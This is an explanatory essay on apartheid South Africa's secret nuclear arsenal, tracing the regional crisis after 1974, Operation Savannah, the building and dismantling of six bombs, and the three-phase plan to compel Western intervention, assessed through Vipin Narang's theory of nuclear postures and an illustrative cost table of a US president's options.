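# South Africa's catalytic nuclear strategy: a secret arsenal meant to draw in the West

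## South Africa's isolation and its six bombs

Between 1979 and 1989 the government of South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons. It ruled for a white minority under apartheid and had few friends abroad. It planned to keep the weapons secret, reveal them privately to Western governments if the country was in danger, and test one openly if no help came. Most scholars of the programme think the aim was to make the United States intervene on South Africa's side. President F. W. de Klerk had the weapons dismantled in 1990 and 1991, making South Africa the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. He announced their existence only in 1993.

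When a weaker state seeks help from a stronger one, political scientists call the weaker state the client and the stronger state the patron. Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by threatening a penalty, such as a fine for parking in a loading bay. Compellence means making someone act by threatening a penalty if they don't, as when a landlord tells a tenant to pay by Friday or leave.

South African officials used the word "deterrent" for everything the bombs were supposed to do, which blurs the difference between deterrence and compellence. De Klerk (1993), in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, told parliament that the emphasis had been on deterrence from the outset. He also said that the government would have told one or more major powers about the weapons "in an attempt to persuade them to intervene". Keeping Soviet forces out is deterrence, but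 bringing in American help is closer to compellence, because an American president who did nothing would have faced a South African nuclear test.

### The region after 1974

Until 1974 South Africa had a buffer to its north. Portugal ruled Angola and Mozambique, and a white minority government ruled Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. The Portuguese let South African forces operate in southern Angola against SWAPO, the guerrilla movement fighting for Namibia's independence. Namibia was then called South West Africa, and South Africa ran it as its own territory.

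In April 1974 the regime in Lisbon fell. Portugal's new government gave Angola and Mozambique independence in 1975 and told the South Africans to stop operating in Angola. By late that year Soviet aircraft were bringing Cuban soldiers and Soviet weapons and advisers into Angola, and the Cuban force eventually reached 50,000. White rule in Rhodesia collapsed at the end of the decade. The new governments in the region sheltered SWAPO and the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement against apartheid. Inside South Africa, the Soweto riots of 1976 shook the government's confidence.

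None of these neighbours could have beaten the South African Defence Force (SADF) in open battle, and white officials knew it. *Apartheid and Aggression*, a study that draws on interviews with the regime's soldiers and diplomats, attributes their fear to the Soviet Union's ability to send troops and advanced equipment faster than South Africa could match them. South Africa could therefore lose its military lead from one year to the next. David Steward, later de Klerk's chief of staff, recalled that the forces in southern Angola never seemed unmanageable, but he and his colleagues worried that more Russian troops could arrive behind them.

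The government called all this the "total onslaught", a phrase in South African strategic writing by 1973. It meant that guerrilla war, sanctions and black protest at home were parts of one campaign directed from Moscow. The government planned to respond with a "total strategy" that turned the armed forces towards a threat by land. Jamie Miller (2017) points out in *Myth and Geopolitics from Below* that anti-communism also helped the government discredit proposals for sharing power and wealth, by treating them as the work of a foreign enemy. But former officials still describe the period as a threat to the country's existence, and their fear was probably sincere.

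Prime Minister John Vorster thought trade and cooperation could persuade black African governments to accept a white-ruled South Africa. His defence minister, P. W. Botha, saw African nationalism as a tool of the communists and wanted to fight them. The two policies conflicted in Angola.

### Operation Savannah

Three movements were competing to rule Angola when the Portuguese left. South African officials classed the Soviet-backed MPLA as communist and its rivals, the FNLA and UNITA, as anti-communist. These labels were rough, since Communist China was training FNLA troops at the time.

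In mid-1975 Vorster's government proposed a joint operation to the Americans, who declined. CIA director William Colby told the National Security Council on 27 June that the United States could work with black African states instead and avoid the trouble a partnership with South Africa would bring. In July Vorster approved 20 million rand of arms for the FNLA and UNITA, and President Gerald Ford approved covert CIA support for the same two movements. Miller describes the efforts as parallel, with little practical coordination.

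The arms did little good because the recipients could not use them effectively. The SADF reported that only white South African troops and commanders would suffice, and Botha argued for sending them. By mid-October, South African columns were driving north through Angola in Operation Savannah. The broad plan, according to Politicsweb's *John Vorster's African adventures*, was to help the two movements force the MPLA to share power in a government of national unity.

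South Africa had meant to support its allies only until 11 November, when Portugal would hand over Angola to whoever controlled it. As the day approached, it was clear that the MPLA would be in control. On 10 November UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, flew secretly to Pretoria and persuaded Vorster to continue and increase South Africa's support. Between November and January the Soviet Union moved more than 12,000 Cuban soldiers to Angola, reinforcing the MPLA's side, according to Africa Is Country's *Kissinger’s secret war in Angola* (2023).

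Vorster then began to seek American help in earnest. On 14 November he gave the American ambassador a confident account of the war and asked for nothing specific. The next day a Reuters journalist broke the story that South African troops were in Angola. Within days South Africa formally requested more American arms for the FNLA and UNITA. In Washington, Colby called a related South African appeal for money to hire mercenaries "political dynamite". He warned that the press would show the MPLA backed by brave Russians and its enemies by "bad South Africans and Americans".

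On 27 November, Ford's Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger (1975), replied in the cable *Angola* that the two movements already had enough for their defence. He also expressed great concern that the Soviets and Cubans might win. Vorster focused on that concern and missed the refusal, and on 3 December he told his cabinet that the Americans were "entirely positive". On 19 December the US Senate voted 54 to 22 to cut off funds for the anti-communist side, and early in 1976 the South Africans withdrew.

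Botha later told parliament that the Americans had encouraged the invasion and then "ruthlessly left [us] in the lurch". Miller thinks this is largely a myth. He argues that South Africa invaded for its own reasons and that Vorster offered to do America's fighting without demanding anything explicit in return. Other accounts give Washington a bigger role. Piero Gleijeses, a historian of Cuban and American policy, writes that the US government urged South Africa to act. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the post-apartheid inquiry into the regime's abuses, found that the US State Department covertly supported the operation, according to the text carried by the public broadcaster SABC.

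These accounts are closer than they look. Miller accepts that American officials knew about the invasion, were happy to benefit from it, and strung the South Africans along in November and December with warm, vague messages, but he denies that anyone made a promise. The cable supports him, since it contained a refusal of the one thing South Africa had formally requested. The betrayal story also suited both governments. It saved Vorster's and Botha's careers, and it let Kissinger blame Congress a few months later, when he needed South African cooperation over Rhodesia and Namibia.

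For the nuclear plan, though, Botha's beliefs matter more than what Kissinger had promised. Botha approved the three-phase strategy as defence minister in April 1978, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology by Barletta and Ellington (1999), and became prime minister that September. If he believed his own speech, he had seen an American administration share his enemy and welcome his army, yet refuse to risk being seen beside it. A client with that experience might well conclude that sympathy was worth little, and that it needed a way to make refusing help worse for its patron than giving it.

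That is an inference, and Savannah also supports a different one. A review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, reports that Botha's supporters gained influence after 1974 by championing military self-reliance. Someone who had given up on the Americans could want a bomb just as much as someone who hoped to force them to act. Miller does not connect the episode to nuclear weapons.

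South Africa's isolation deepened after Angola. In *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995), Frank Pabian, an American analyst who followed the programme for more than twenty years, lists two perceived betrayals, Savannah and Britain's decision in 1975 to end the Simon's Town Agreement on naval defence. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted the nuclear test site in the Kalahari, South Africa lost its seat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the UN Security Council made an arms embargo mandatory. In his speech, De Klerk gave the same grievance as one reason for the bomb, saying that South Africa could not count on outside help if it was attacked.

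### The arsenal

The hard part of building a simple bomb is getting the explosive material. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb of the South African type needs highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains a far larger share. South Africa mined plenty of uranium and had developed its own way of enriching it, by passing uranium in gas form, mixed with hydrogen, through stationary vortex tubes. Each pass separates the isotopes only slightly, so the gas must go through many stages. Construction of the pilot plant, called the Y Plant, began near Pretoria in 1971. Stumpf (1995), who headed the state Atomic Energy Corporation, says the plant reached full operation in March 1977 and produced its first small quantity of HEU in January 1978. The explosives programme was at first officially for peaceful uses such as mining, and officials and historians disagree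 about when it became military.

By November 1979 the plant had produced 55 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 80 per cent. The scientists fitted it into a device they had built the year before, making it the country's first with an HEU core. It was a gun-type device, which fires one piece of HEU into another so that together they sustain a chain reaction. André Buys, who later chaired the working group on nuclear strategy at the state arms company Armscor, said South Africa did not need a test to trust its design because the Americans had dropped a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first.

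No aircraft could deliver the 1979 device. Its makers intended it for an underground demonstration, and engineers could have prepared it within a few days of an order. It remained South Africa's only device for some time because a runaway chemical reaction between the uranium gas and the hydrogen shut the Y Plant in August 1979, and the plant produced no more HEU until July 1981.

Armscor, which took over the design and building of the weapons in 1979, finished its first device in 1982. Barletta and Ellington found sources for both April and December of that year, but all agree that South Africa had no deliverable weapon before 1982. Armscor then completed roughly one device every eighteen months, but it did not finish what it called its first "qualified production model", a bomb for a modified Buccaneer aircraft, until August 1987. Each bomb held an estimated 50 to 60 kilograms of HEU and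 would have had a yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb.

South Africa planned seven devices, which de Klerk described as the minimum for testing and for keeping a credible deterrent afterwards. It completed six, counting the 1979 device that the atomic energy scientists had built before Armscor took over. The seventh stayed unfinished, though its HEU core and some other parts had been made. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists all six as air-deliverable. Barletta and Ellington's chronology points to five air-deliverable bombs plus the 1979 demonstration device. The difference matters little for a plan whose last step was a test, since a device that could only explode in a shaft would have been enough.

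Armscor kept the bombs disassembled, with the nuclear and non-nuclear parts in separate vaults. Assembling a device required four codes, one of which only the head of government knew. The article *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (1993), in Foreign Affairs, puts the program's total cost at about 750 million rand and its workforce at around 400 at any one time. The ANC doubted the cost figure because billions of rand had gone to the atomic energy budget over the years.

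### Dismantlement and disclosure

When de Klerk became president in September 1989, the threat that the government had used to justify the bombs was receding. South Africa, Angola and Cuba had signed an agreement in December 1988 for Namibia's independence and the withdrawal of the 50,000 Cuban troops, and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk also wanted South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, to help end its isolation. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who examined the programme in person, says that internal rivalry and missed deadlines also helped persuade the government to give it up.

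De Klerk signed the order to dismantle the bombs on 26 February 1990. Technicians began work on the first device that July and took the weapons apart one at a time. Removing half of every device at once would have been faster, but the slower method left South Africa with a working bomb until the last one was dismantled. The technicians had nearly finished by the end of June 1991, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July. The government still did not disclose that it had built nuclear weapons, and the treaty did not require it to.

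De Klerk disclosed the arsenal in a speech to parliament on 24 March 1993. By then some foreign governments were accusing South Africa of hiding part of its enriched uranium, and he said he wanted to remove any doubt. Asked about the years of official denials, he told reporters "It wasn't a lie" and said the purpose had been to leave people uncertain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*.

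His government had destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents about the programme, according to South African History Online. Barletta and Ellington record that officials destroyed the last papers on nuclear policy-making on the day of the speech. Much of the evidence about the bombs' purpose therefore comes from the later recollections of the few people who knew about them. Many of them spoke after South Africa had made giving up the bomb part of its new international standing, which gave them a reason to play down any strategic use the weapons might have had.

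## The three phases, step by step

South Africa planned to disclose its nuclear arsenal in stages, first privately and then publicly. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls this a catalytic posture: holding nuclear weapons to make a patron intervene, rather than to fight or retaliate.

The table sets out each step. The three phases follow the descriptions in *Foreign Affairs* and in Barletta and Ellington. The ocean detonation and the fourth stage come from an interview that André Buys, the Armscor strategist, gave for *Apartheid and Aggression*.

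| Step | Trigger | Audience | Action | Reaction hoped for | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: uncertainty | None; this was the peacetime policy | Everyone, especially the Soviet Union and its allies | Neither confirm nor deny having the bomb | Caution, because enemies could not rule a bomb out | None |
| Phase 2: private disclosure | A serious military threat | Western governments, chiefly the United States | Tell them in secret about the bombs | Pressure on Moscow, or military help | None strictly, though a working device would make the claim easier to believe |
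| Phase 3: open disclosure | No help after Phase 2 | The world | Announce the arsenal, or explode a device underground | Western intervention, or an enemy that stops | For a test, one device and a shaft |
| Phase 3, further step | A threat that continues after the underground test | The world, including the attacker | Explode a bomb over the ocean about 1,000 km to the south | The same, with proof that South Africa could deliver a bomb | An air-deliverable bomb and an aircraft |
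| Fourth stage, never approved | An attack that continues after the ocean detonation | The invading army | Use nuclear weapons on troops crossing the border | An end to the invasion | Deliverable bombs |

### Phase 1: uncertainty

Buys said that Phase 1 needed no physical hardware, since the idea was to "just keep them guessing". Officials called it the strategy of uncertainty. An enemy that suspected South Africa had a bomb would have to plan for that possibility, and South Africa would not have to admit to anything.

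Horton (1999), in *Out of (South) Africa*, gives a stricter version, taken from the analyst David Albright, in which the government denied having a nuclear capability. In practice, officials issued denials for years but also dropped hints. The hints mattered because the capability could not have deterred anyone if everyone had believed the denials. In a 1979 speech quoted in *Apartheid and Aggression*, Botha warned that the country's enemies might yet discover "military weapons they don't know about". The interior minister warned that South Africa would use every means it had if attacked, then immediately mentioned its new enrichment plant and its uranium reserves.

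### Phase 2: private disclosure

If the military threat grew, the government would tell the United States, and perhaps other Western powers, about the bombs. Buys recalled that the message was roughly that South Africa had a problem and had nuclear weapons, so would they please intervene. He named Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher as leaders South African politicians could talk to. Neither was in office in 1978, so he was describing the plan as it stood in the 1980s, which may differ slightly from what Botha first approved.

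The Americans might have helped by pressing the Soviet Union to hold back the Angolans and Cubans, or by sending South Africa conventional reinforcements.

It is not clear whether the private message would have included a threat. As Foreign Affairs describes Phase 2, the government would only reveal that it had the bomb, but according to *Apartheid and Aggression*, it would have told Washington that it intended to test one. News of a coming test would have given an American president a deadline for responding, whereas he could have learned that the bombs existed and still done nothing.

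The foreign minister, Pik Botha (no relation to P. W.), promised Reagan that South Africa would not test a nuclear weapon without telling Washington first. If the government kept that promise, a Phase 3 test could not have surprised Washington, and the warning would have been one more chance to apply pressure.

### Phase 3: announcement, test and ocean detonation

If private disclosure failed, the government would go public. It could announce that it had nuclear weapons or explode one underground at Vastrap, the military range in the Kalahari Desert where engineers had drilled two test shafts roughly 200 metres deep.

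Buys described a further step, in which the air force would carry out a mock attack by flying out over the ocean and detonating a nuclear weapon about 1,000 kilometres south of the country. This would prove that South Africa could drop a bomb on a target, while an underground explosion would prove only that the bomb worked.

It is uncertain where this step belonged. In *Apartheid and Aggression*, Buys places it after an underground test that has failed to relieve the threat. Arceneaux (2019), who also interviewed Buys, reports in *Beyond the Rubicon* that the ocean detonation was a substitute in case an underground test was impossible. In Albright's account, given in Horton, it was a contingency in case governments remained unconvinced. The planners may never have settled the question, or Buys may have remembered it differently at different times.

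South Africa could not have carried out most of this when the government approved the plan. An underground test became possible only with the device of November 1979, and the ocean detonation only with Armscor's first deliverable bomb in 1982. That bomb was crude, and Horton quotes a description of it as deliverable only by "kicking it out the back of a plane".

The estimate that engineers needed only a few days to prepare a test probably covers preparing the device but not the shaft. After a Soviet satellite spotted the site in 1977, South Africa covered the shafts with concrete slabs and left, and Barletta and Ellington record no work to check the shafts' condition until 1988. For much of the 1980s, an underground test may therefore have taken more than a few days to prepare.

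### The fourth stage that nobody approved

Buys said that he and his colleagues debated a fourth stage in case South Africa exploded a bomb over the ocean and the invaders kept coming. It would have involved tactical use of the bombs against troops as they crossed the border, but the politicians never approved it. Buys and Stumpf both told Arceneaux that if the three phases failed, the leaders planned to hold the bombs back for fear of Soviet retaliation.

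This left the plan with a weakness. Its last step, the ocean detonation, was a demonstration with nothing planned to follow it, so it could frighten an invader only if he thought the next bomb might hit him.

Some military preparations went further than the policy. According to Horton, pilots practised a bombing manoeuvre for nuclear weapons as early as 1976, three years before South Africa had a device with an HEU core, and the SADF reportedly drew up contingency lists of targets. Engineers looked at designs for nuclear artillery and missiles, but the government never approved building them.

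Horton also reports that Armscor officials admitted at a 1995 press briefing that Luanda, the Angolan capital, had been a nuclear target in case peace talks failed and fighting resumed in 1987. Other South African officials deny that they ever had a strategy for using the weapons. Both could be right, since armed forces often draw up plans that their governments have not adopted. But targeting Luanda is hard to reconcile with Buys's account, in which even the stage that politicians refused to approve targeted only troops crossing South Africa's borders.

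### When to move from one phase to the next

The most important detail of the plan, what would have made the government move to Phase 2, is still unclear. In interviews for *Apartheid and Aggression*, several political and military leaders suggested that Cuban or Angolan forces crossing into Namibia would have been enough. De Klerk told parliament only that the government would have acted if the situation in southern Africa were to "deteriorate seriously". Barletta and Ellington describe the trigger as a threat to South African territory. According to Albright, the country had to have its "back to the wall".

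The government would have reached these points at very different times. An army coming from Angola would have crossed the Cunene River into Namibia, then had to travel the length of the country to reach the Orange River, the border with South Africa. A government that waited for a threat to its own soil might therefore have waited a long time after the first Cubans crossed the Cunene.

Some evidence suggests South Africa would have acted at the earlier point. Explaining his government's terms for peace, Pik Botha said it was not ready to exchange a war on the Cunene for a war on the Orange. He feared that the Soviet Union would threaten South Africa from Namibia if SWAPO governed it. His reasoning explains why the officials named Namibia in interviews, though he was not talking about the bomb.

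Horton writes that a 1985 review added specific criteria for moving from one phase to the next, and that Armscor expanded the strategy into a document of 30 to 40 pages. The document listed the political, military and diplomatic conditions for each decision, but Horton does not say what they were. The conditions may not have been binding, since Barletta and Ellington write that the government would move to a new phase and then "consider" disclosure or a test.

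The plan never formally left Phase 1. Foreign Affairs attributes this to the lack of any overt military threat, but some writers read Armscor's 1988 return to Vastrap as a signal to Washington and Moscow.

### Who could give the order

The head of government controlled the programme. He consulted the relevant ministers, the chief of the SADF, the head of the atomic energy programme and, after 1979, the chairman of Armscor. Foreign Affairs reports that they took all decisions unanimously, though that may not mean they argued freely. After 1978 the State Security Council replaced the cabinet as the main foreign policy body, and a general who served on it recalled that the views of Botha and his defence minister, Magnus Malan, dominated the discussion.

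Taking a bomb out of storage required more people. Besides the head of government, three senior officials each held one of the four codes, so nobody could assemble a device alone. Arceneaux gives a fuller procedure, based on a 1990 memorandum from the chief of the SADF to Malan and on his interview with Buys:

1. The president would give the order to the minister of defence and the minister of energy affairs.
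2. The defence minister would pass it to the chief of the SADF and to an Armscor official. The energy minister would send a separate code to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Corporation.
3. The SADF chief and the corporation's chairman would each give half of the vault code to a representative.
4. The Armscor official would unlock the vault once he had both halves, and the two representatives would remove part of the bomb together.
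5. They would repeat the process at the second vault for the other part of the bomb.
6. Senior politicians would supply another code to release a mechanical lock inside the assembled bomb. Until then the lock stopped one piece of uranium from reaching the other.

For an air drop, the two parts would have travelled to an air base in separate vaults. Technicians would have joined them only when they were ready to fit the bomb to its delivery system, and the crew would have received the final arming codes just before releasing the bomb. The same separation rules applied to underground tests.

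The two descriptions of the codes do not match exactly. They may describe the same system, since two half-codes for each of two vaults would make four, but that is a guess.

The controls developed slowly. Arceneaux finds no systematic study of command and control before 1982, and the arrangements stayed largely informal until Buys led the 1985 review. Arceneaux thinks South Africa could keep such tight central control because no enemy in the region had stronger conventional forces. Its leaders did not need to give bombs to field commanders for quick use, and they worried more about threats to their rule at home. Horton argues that the plan itself required strict custody, because a government that hoped to compel American action had to rule out any accidental release.

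### April or October 1978

After the discovery of the Kalahari site in August 1977, Vorster called his senior officials together and ordered them to draft a nuclear strategy.

In one entry for April 1978, Barletta and Ellington write that Vorster formally approved the officials' draft on the country's nuclear future, and in another that Botha approved the three-phase strategy as defence minister. But Foreign Affairs dates the formal approval to October 1978, when Botha was prime minister. Arceneaux credits Botha with the approval, without giving a month, and writes that Vorster had tacitly approved the strategy.

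The two dates could mark stages of a single decision. Armscor officials said that in October 1978 Botha shifted the programme's emphasis from peaceful explosives to weapons. He may have backed the strategy as a minister in April, then confirmed it and decided to build the weapons in October, a month after taking over the government. This sequence would account for both dates, but it is a reconstruction.

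The accounts may also disagree because each source remembered the decision that mattered most to its own organisation. Stumpf, of the Atomic Energy Corporation, dates Botha's approval to April. Armscor dates the shift to weapons to October, soon before it took over the work.

Whichever date is right, the government approved the strategy after years of work on nuclear explosives but before it had a device with an HEU core. Approval may not have changed much at first. Arceneaux describes the strategy as largely informal until the 1985 review, which would mean that for seven years it was closer to an understanding among a few men than to a set of orders.

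### The evidence for the plan

De Klerk's speech is the best-known source, and it confirms the central idea of privately telling a major power about the arsenal so that it would intervene. Most of the detail comes from interviews, many of them conducted decades after the events. These involved fewer people than the number of publications suggests. *Apartheid and Aggression* and Arceneaux both draw on conversations with Buys, and Stumpf is a source for Arceneaux and for Barletta and Ellington.

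Buys is still a fairly good witness, because he volunteered that his colleagues had discussed using the bombs on troops, whereas former officials usually play down any military purpose for them. But historians can't easily check his account against the files, since the government had destroyed most of them by March 1993 and others remain classified. The evidence for custody is better than that for the phases, because the 1990 memorandum survives.

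One surviving document does discuss the strategy. The South African Department of Foreign Affairs' *A Balanced Approach to the NPT* (1988) is a Top Secret report dated 1 September, ten years after the plan. It is about whether and how South Africa should join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it, the diplomats gave their own view of objections from Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation, and called for a "strategy of uncertainty" about the country's nuclear capability. In April of that year, American analysts had judged in the CIA's *South Africa* (1988) that Pretoria had decided to take steps towards accepting the treaty.

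*Apartheid and Aggression* quotes an internal memo that appears to be this report. The memo's writers recommended creating conflicting impressions of South Africa's nuclear capability, because greater uncertainty would deter more. They wrote that the government should consider "covert disclosure and eventual overt displays of strength" only if the conventional balance turned against South Africa. These steps match the three phases, but the trigger differs from those in other accounts.

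The report shows that officials were using the sequence before de Klerk's speech, so nobody invented it in 1993 to make the programme look respectable. It cannot show what Botha approved in 1978, because it was written after Buys's review had formalised the strategy. The report was also advice from a ministry with little say over the bombs. Many of the ministry's diplomats doubted that nuclear weapons were any use to South Africa, and the State Security Council had dismissed their views. The quoted passage refers to deterrence but not to Western help.

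## The view that the bombs were meant to bring Western help

One argument for this view is that South Africa could have done little else with six crude bombs. Its aircraft could not reach the Soviet Union, so it could not threaten Moscow with retaliation. It could have bombed Cuban or Angolan troops, but Stumpf writes that the government expected such an attack to bring "international retaliation on a massive scale". South Africa was able to carry out an underground test, which would have killed nobody but would have set back US efforts to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. On this view, the bombs were meant to influence the United States, one of the few countries strong enough to help South Africa against its enemies in Angola.

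### Narang's three postures

Narang developed the idea in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), a book about six nuclear states smaller than the superpowers: France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa. A nuclear posture is a state's weapons together with its plans and rules for using them. Narang sorted the six states' postures by what each state mainly wanted its weapons to do:

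- **Catalytic:** make a patron intervene in a crisis.
- **Assured retaliation:** promise a nuclear strike in return for a nuclear attack. This takes enough weapons, hidden well enough, to survive the enemy's first blow.
- **Asymmetric escalation:** threaten to use nuclear weapons first, against an attack by conventional forces.

He then offered a theory of why a state picks one posture over another. Shaw, in *Posture Matters, but Stability Matters More*, lays it out as a sequence, which amounts to four questions:

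1. Does the state have a reliable patron? If so, it picks the catalytic posture.
2. If not, does it face a nearby enemy with stronger conventional forces? If so, it picks asymmetric escalation.
3. If not, do its civilian leaders keep the military under tight control? If so, they pick assured retaliation, which is easier to run from the centre.
4. If they give the military more freedom, can the state afford asymmetric escalation? If so, it picks that, and otherwise assured retaliation.

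In *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (2015), by McAllister, Coe and colleagues, three political scientists reviewed the book and Narang replied. He explained why a state would look first to a patron. A state that expects help can avoid the political damage of declaring its bombs and the expense and danger of keeping weapons ready for the battlefield. In return, it gives up some power to deter and risks the patron not coming to its aid.

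According to Narang's statistics, states with a catalytic posture deterred few attacks, and only asymmetric escalation clearly reduced conflict. One reviewer, Andrew Coe, calls these statistics the weakest part of Narang's book. Coe argues that a state in a dangerous region may both choose a catalytic posture and suffer more attacks, and that Narang did not separate the effect of the posture from the effect of the danger. Narang answers that he included the balance of conventional forces, which is close to a measure of danger.

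Another reviewer, Alexandre Debs, was puzzled that states would choose a weak deterrent whenever they could get it. He suggested that the catalytic posture makes sense as the cheapest way to escape a threat to the state's survival. The third reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, said the only fair test of the posture is whether the patron intervenes. Narang largely agreed with both. By Montgomery's standard, South Africa's plan would have failed if Washington had heard the message and done nothing, but a Cuban advance into Namibia would not in itself have meant failure.

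Israel and Pakistan are Narang's other catalytic cases, and both sought American help in a crisis, which South Africa never did. Montgomery says Israel's signals to Washington brought fresh conventional munitions during the 1973 war, and Patriot missile defences of doubtful military value during the 1991 Gulf War. Pakistan had the same posture during its crises with India in 1986–87 and 1990. India massed troops but did not invade, and Coe notes that the United States intervened effectively each time. Pakistan changed to asymmetric escalation after testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Narang thinks Israel moved to assured retaliation after 1991, though Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Postures* (2015), doubts that this label fits a country that rejects mutual deterrence with its neighbours. These cases suggest that a catalytic posture can work, but they are an imperfect guide to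 South Africa. The United States had strong reasons of its own to protect Israel and Pakistan, so it is hard to know how much help it would have given anyway.

### Whether South Africa had a patron

South Africa is a difficult case for Narang's theory. Coe points out that Narang put the chance of an American rescue at perhaps "only slightly higher" than zero. If that counts as having a reliable patron, Coe argues, the term is meaningless, because France, India and China could each have expected at least as much from the United States in a severe attack.

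Narang replies that the leaders' beliefs are what matter. He says there is abundant documentation that leaders in Pretoria thought the Americans would "come running" if South Africa came under attack and threatened a test. French, Indian and Chinese leaders had no such belief. He concedes that American leaders were less sure, and he scored his theory as only "partially correct" for South Africa. Debs would have scored it as fully correct, because he thinks any account of a policy has to include its makers' beliefs. Shaw objects that Narang's theory relies on objective facts, even though whether a patron is available depends partly on how leaders see it.

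Some South African officials doubted that the United States would help. *Apartheid and Aggression* quotes Major General Gert Opperman, military secretary to the defence minister, as saying he didn't think "we ever considered the Americans to be reliable". In 1977 the South African ambassador wrote to his minister that the country could expect "little overt understanding and no assistance" from the United States.

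*Apartheid and Aggression* offers a better explanation than Narang's. South African officials thought the United States was very unlikely to help a South Africa without nuclear weapons, and this doubt was part of the reason for the strategy. A client has no reason to pressure a patron that is certain to help or certain to refuse, so the posture is useful when the patron probably won't help but might be persuaded to. If so, "reliable patron" is the wrong name for Narang's condition, and South Africa's doubts about Washington fit the catalytic reading quite well.

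On Narang's theory, if South Africa had no patron, it should have chosen assured retaliation, because its army was stronger than any neighbour's and its politicians kept tight control of the military. Yet its leaders planned to hold the bombs back if the three phases failed, which is close to the opposite of promising to retaliate. If they had instead counted the Soviet reinforcements they feared as a stronger enemy, they should have chosen asymmetric escalation, but they refused to approve the battlefield use that this strategy requires.

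Coe and Debs argue more broadly that Narang could drop his questions about civilian control and money, because the patron and the balance of forces explain nearly all his cases. Narang says the shorter version gives the right answers for India and China, but for the wrong reasons. The dispute matters little for South Africa, where the explanation depends entirely on the patron.

### Catalytic war

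Narang's term is easy to confuse with an older one, "catalytic war." Cold War strategists used that phrase for a war between the United States and the Soviet Union that a third party had deliberately set off through deception, for instance by firing a missile that the Americans would blame on the Soviets.

South Africa planned to tell Washington that it had the bomb and what it wanted in return. The plan did not require a war between the superpowers, since American pressure on Moscow might have been enough. It would have led to such a war only if American troops had come to southern Africa and fought Soviet ones. South African leaders were anxious to avoid a bigger Soviet presence in the region, so in that case the plan would have failed even though the United States had decided to help.

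### The patron's choice

An American president who had just received the Phase 2 message could ignore South Africa, help it, or punish it, for instance with new sanctions. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody in Pretoria or Washington is known to have made such a calculation. They assume that an open South African test would do the United States 10 units of political damage, as the president judges it. The expected damage is 10 multiplied by the chance of a test.

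| Response | Cost of the response itself | Chance of a test | Expected cost of a test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| Help | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Punish | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Help, if association with apartheid doubles the price | 8 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |

The threat makes helping South Africa better for the president than ignoring it. Without the threat, he would lose nothing by ignoring South Africa, but now he loses 6 by ignoring it and only 5 by helping. He loses just 4 by punishing it, however, so a president who compares all three options will punish. If being seen with the apartheid government raises the loss from the help itself from 4 to 8, his total loss from helping rises to 9, making it the worst of the three options.

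The same calculation gives the largest burden a president would accept in order to help. Helping lowers the chance of a test from 0.6 to 0.1, which is worth 5 to him, so he prefers helping to ignoring South Africa only if the burden is less than 5. He prefers helping to punishing only if it is less than 3. A client can easily forget to compare help with punishment, because punishment is the response it least wants to think about.

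Help is the president's best choice only if he strongly dislikes the prospect of a test. If he puts the harm from a test at 15 instead of 10, help and punishment tie at 5.5, and above 15 help is better. South African officials had some reason to hope he would dislike it that much. They knew that Washington opposed a South African bomb, and according to *Apartheid and Aggression* they paid close attention to how the Americans had treated other countries that were acquiring one, including India.

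The president must also believe the threat. If he puts the chance of a test at 0.4 instead of 0.6, his expected loss from ignoring South Africa is 4, which is less than the loss of 5 from helping. He would have reason to doubt the threat, since a test would have brought South Africa more sanctions and ended whatever sympathy it had left. A government with much to lose might not go through with it, so the threat becomes more believable as the client becomes more desperate. This may be one reason the planners saved Phase 2 for a crisis.

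The president must then trust that help will prevent the test. South Africa would still have had its bombs after the Americans had helped, and nothing in the plan required it to give them up. It could have sent the same message again the next year. If the president thinks that help leaves a 0.3 chance of a test, his expected loss from helping is 7, and he would do better to ignore the message. Pik Botha's promise to tell Washington before any test would have reassured him only slightly, because it did not rule out a test.

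Finally, the president must have no easier response, and the obvious one is to punish the client. How well punishment works depends on how much the client still has to lose. Stumpf argues that isolation can reach a point where it pushes a country towards the bomb, and he thinks the United States reached that point with South Africa. Washington had cut off fuel for the research reactor and kept the money South Africa had already paid for it. It also blocked the export of uranium it had enriched for the Koeberg power station, while still demanding payment for the enrichment. Stumpf says Washington thereby lost the little influence it had over the nuclear programme.

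Stumpf ran the organisation that these measures hurt, so he is not a neutral judge of them. But if he is right, punishment might have left a 0.5 chance of a test instead of 0.3. The president's loss from punishing would then be 6, against 5 from helping, so helping would again be his best choice. South Africa's isolation weakened the threat of new penalties, but the policies that caused it also made the country embarrassing to help. That embarrassment could easily matter more. If the political damage from helping is set at 8, weak punishment changes nothing, because the president's total loss is 9 from helping and 6 from either alternative.

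The table also leaves out anything the United States might gain from helping. Suppose the president already wants to stop the Soviet Union in Angola and values this at 2. The net loss from helping falls from 4 to 2, and the total for that option falls to 3, which is lower than even the 4 for punishment. I find the catalytic reading most plausible in this form, where the bomb tips a decision that was already close. But a president would also have to consider what other governments would learn if he rewarded one for threatening a test, and this raises the net loss from helping again.

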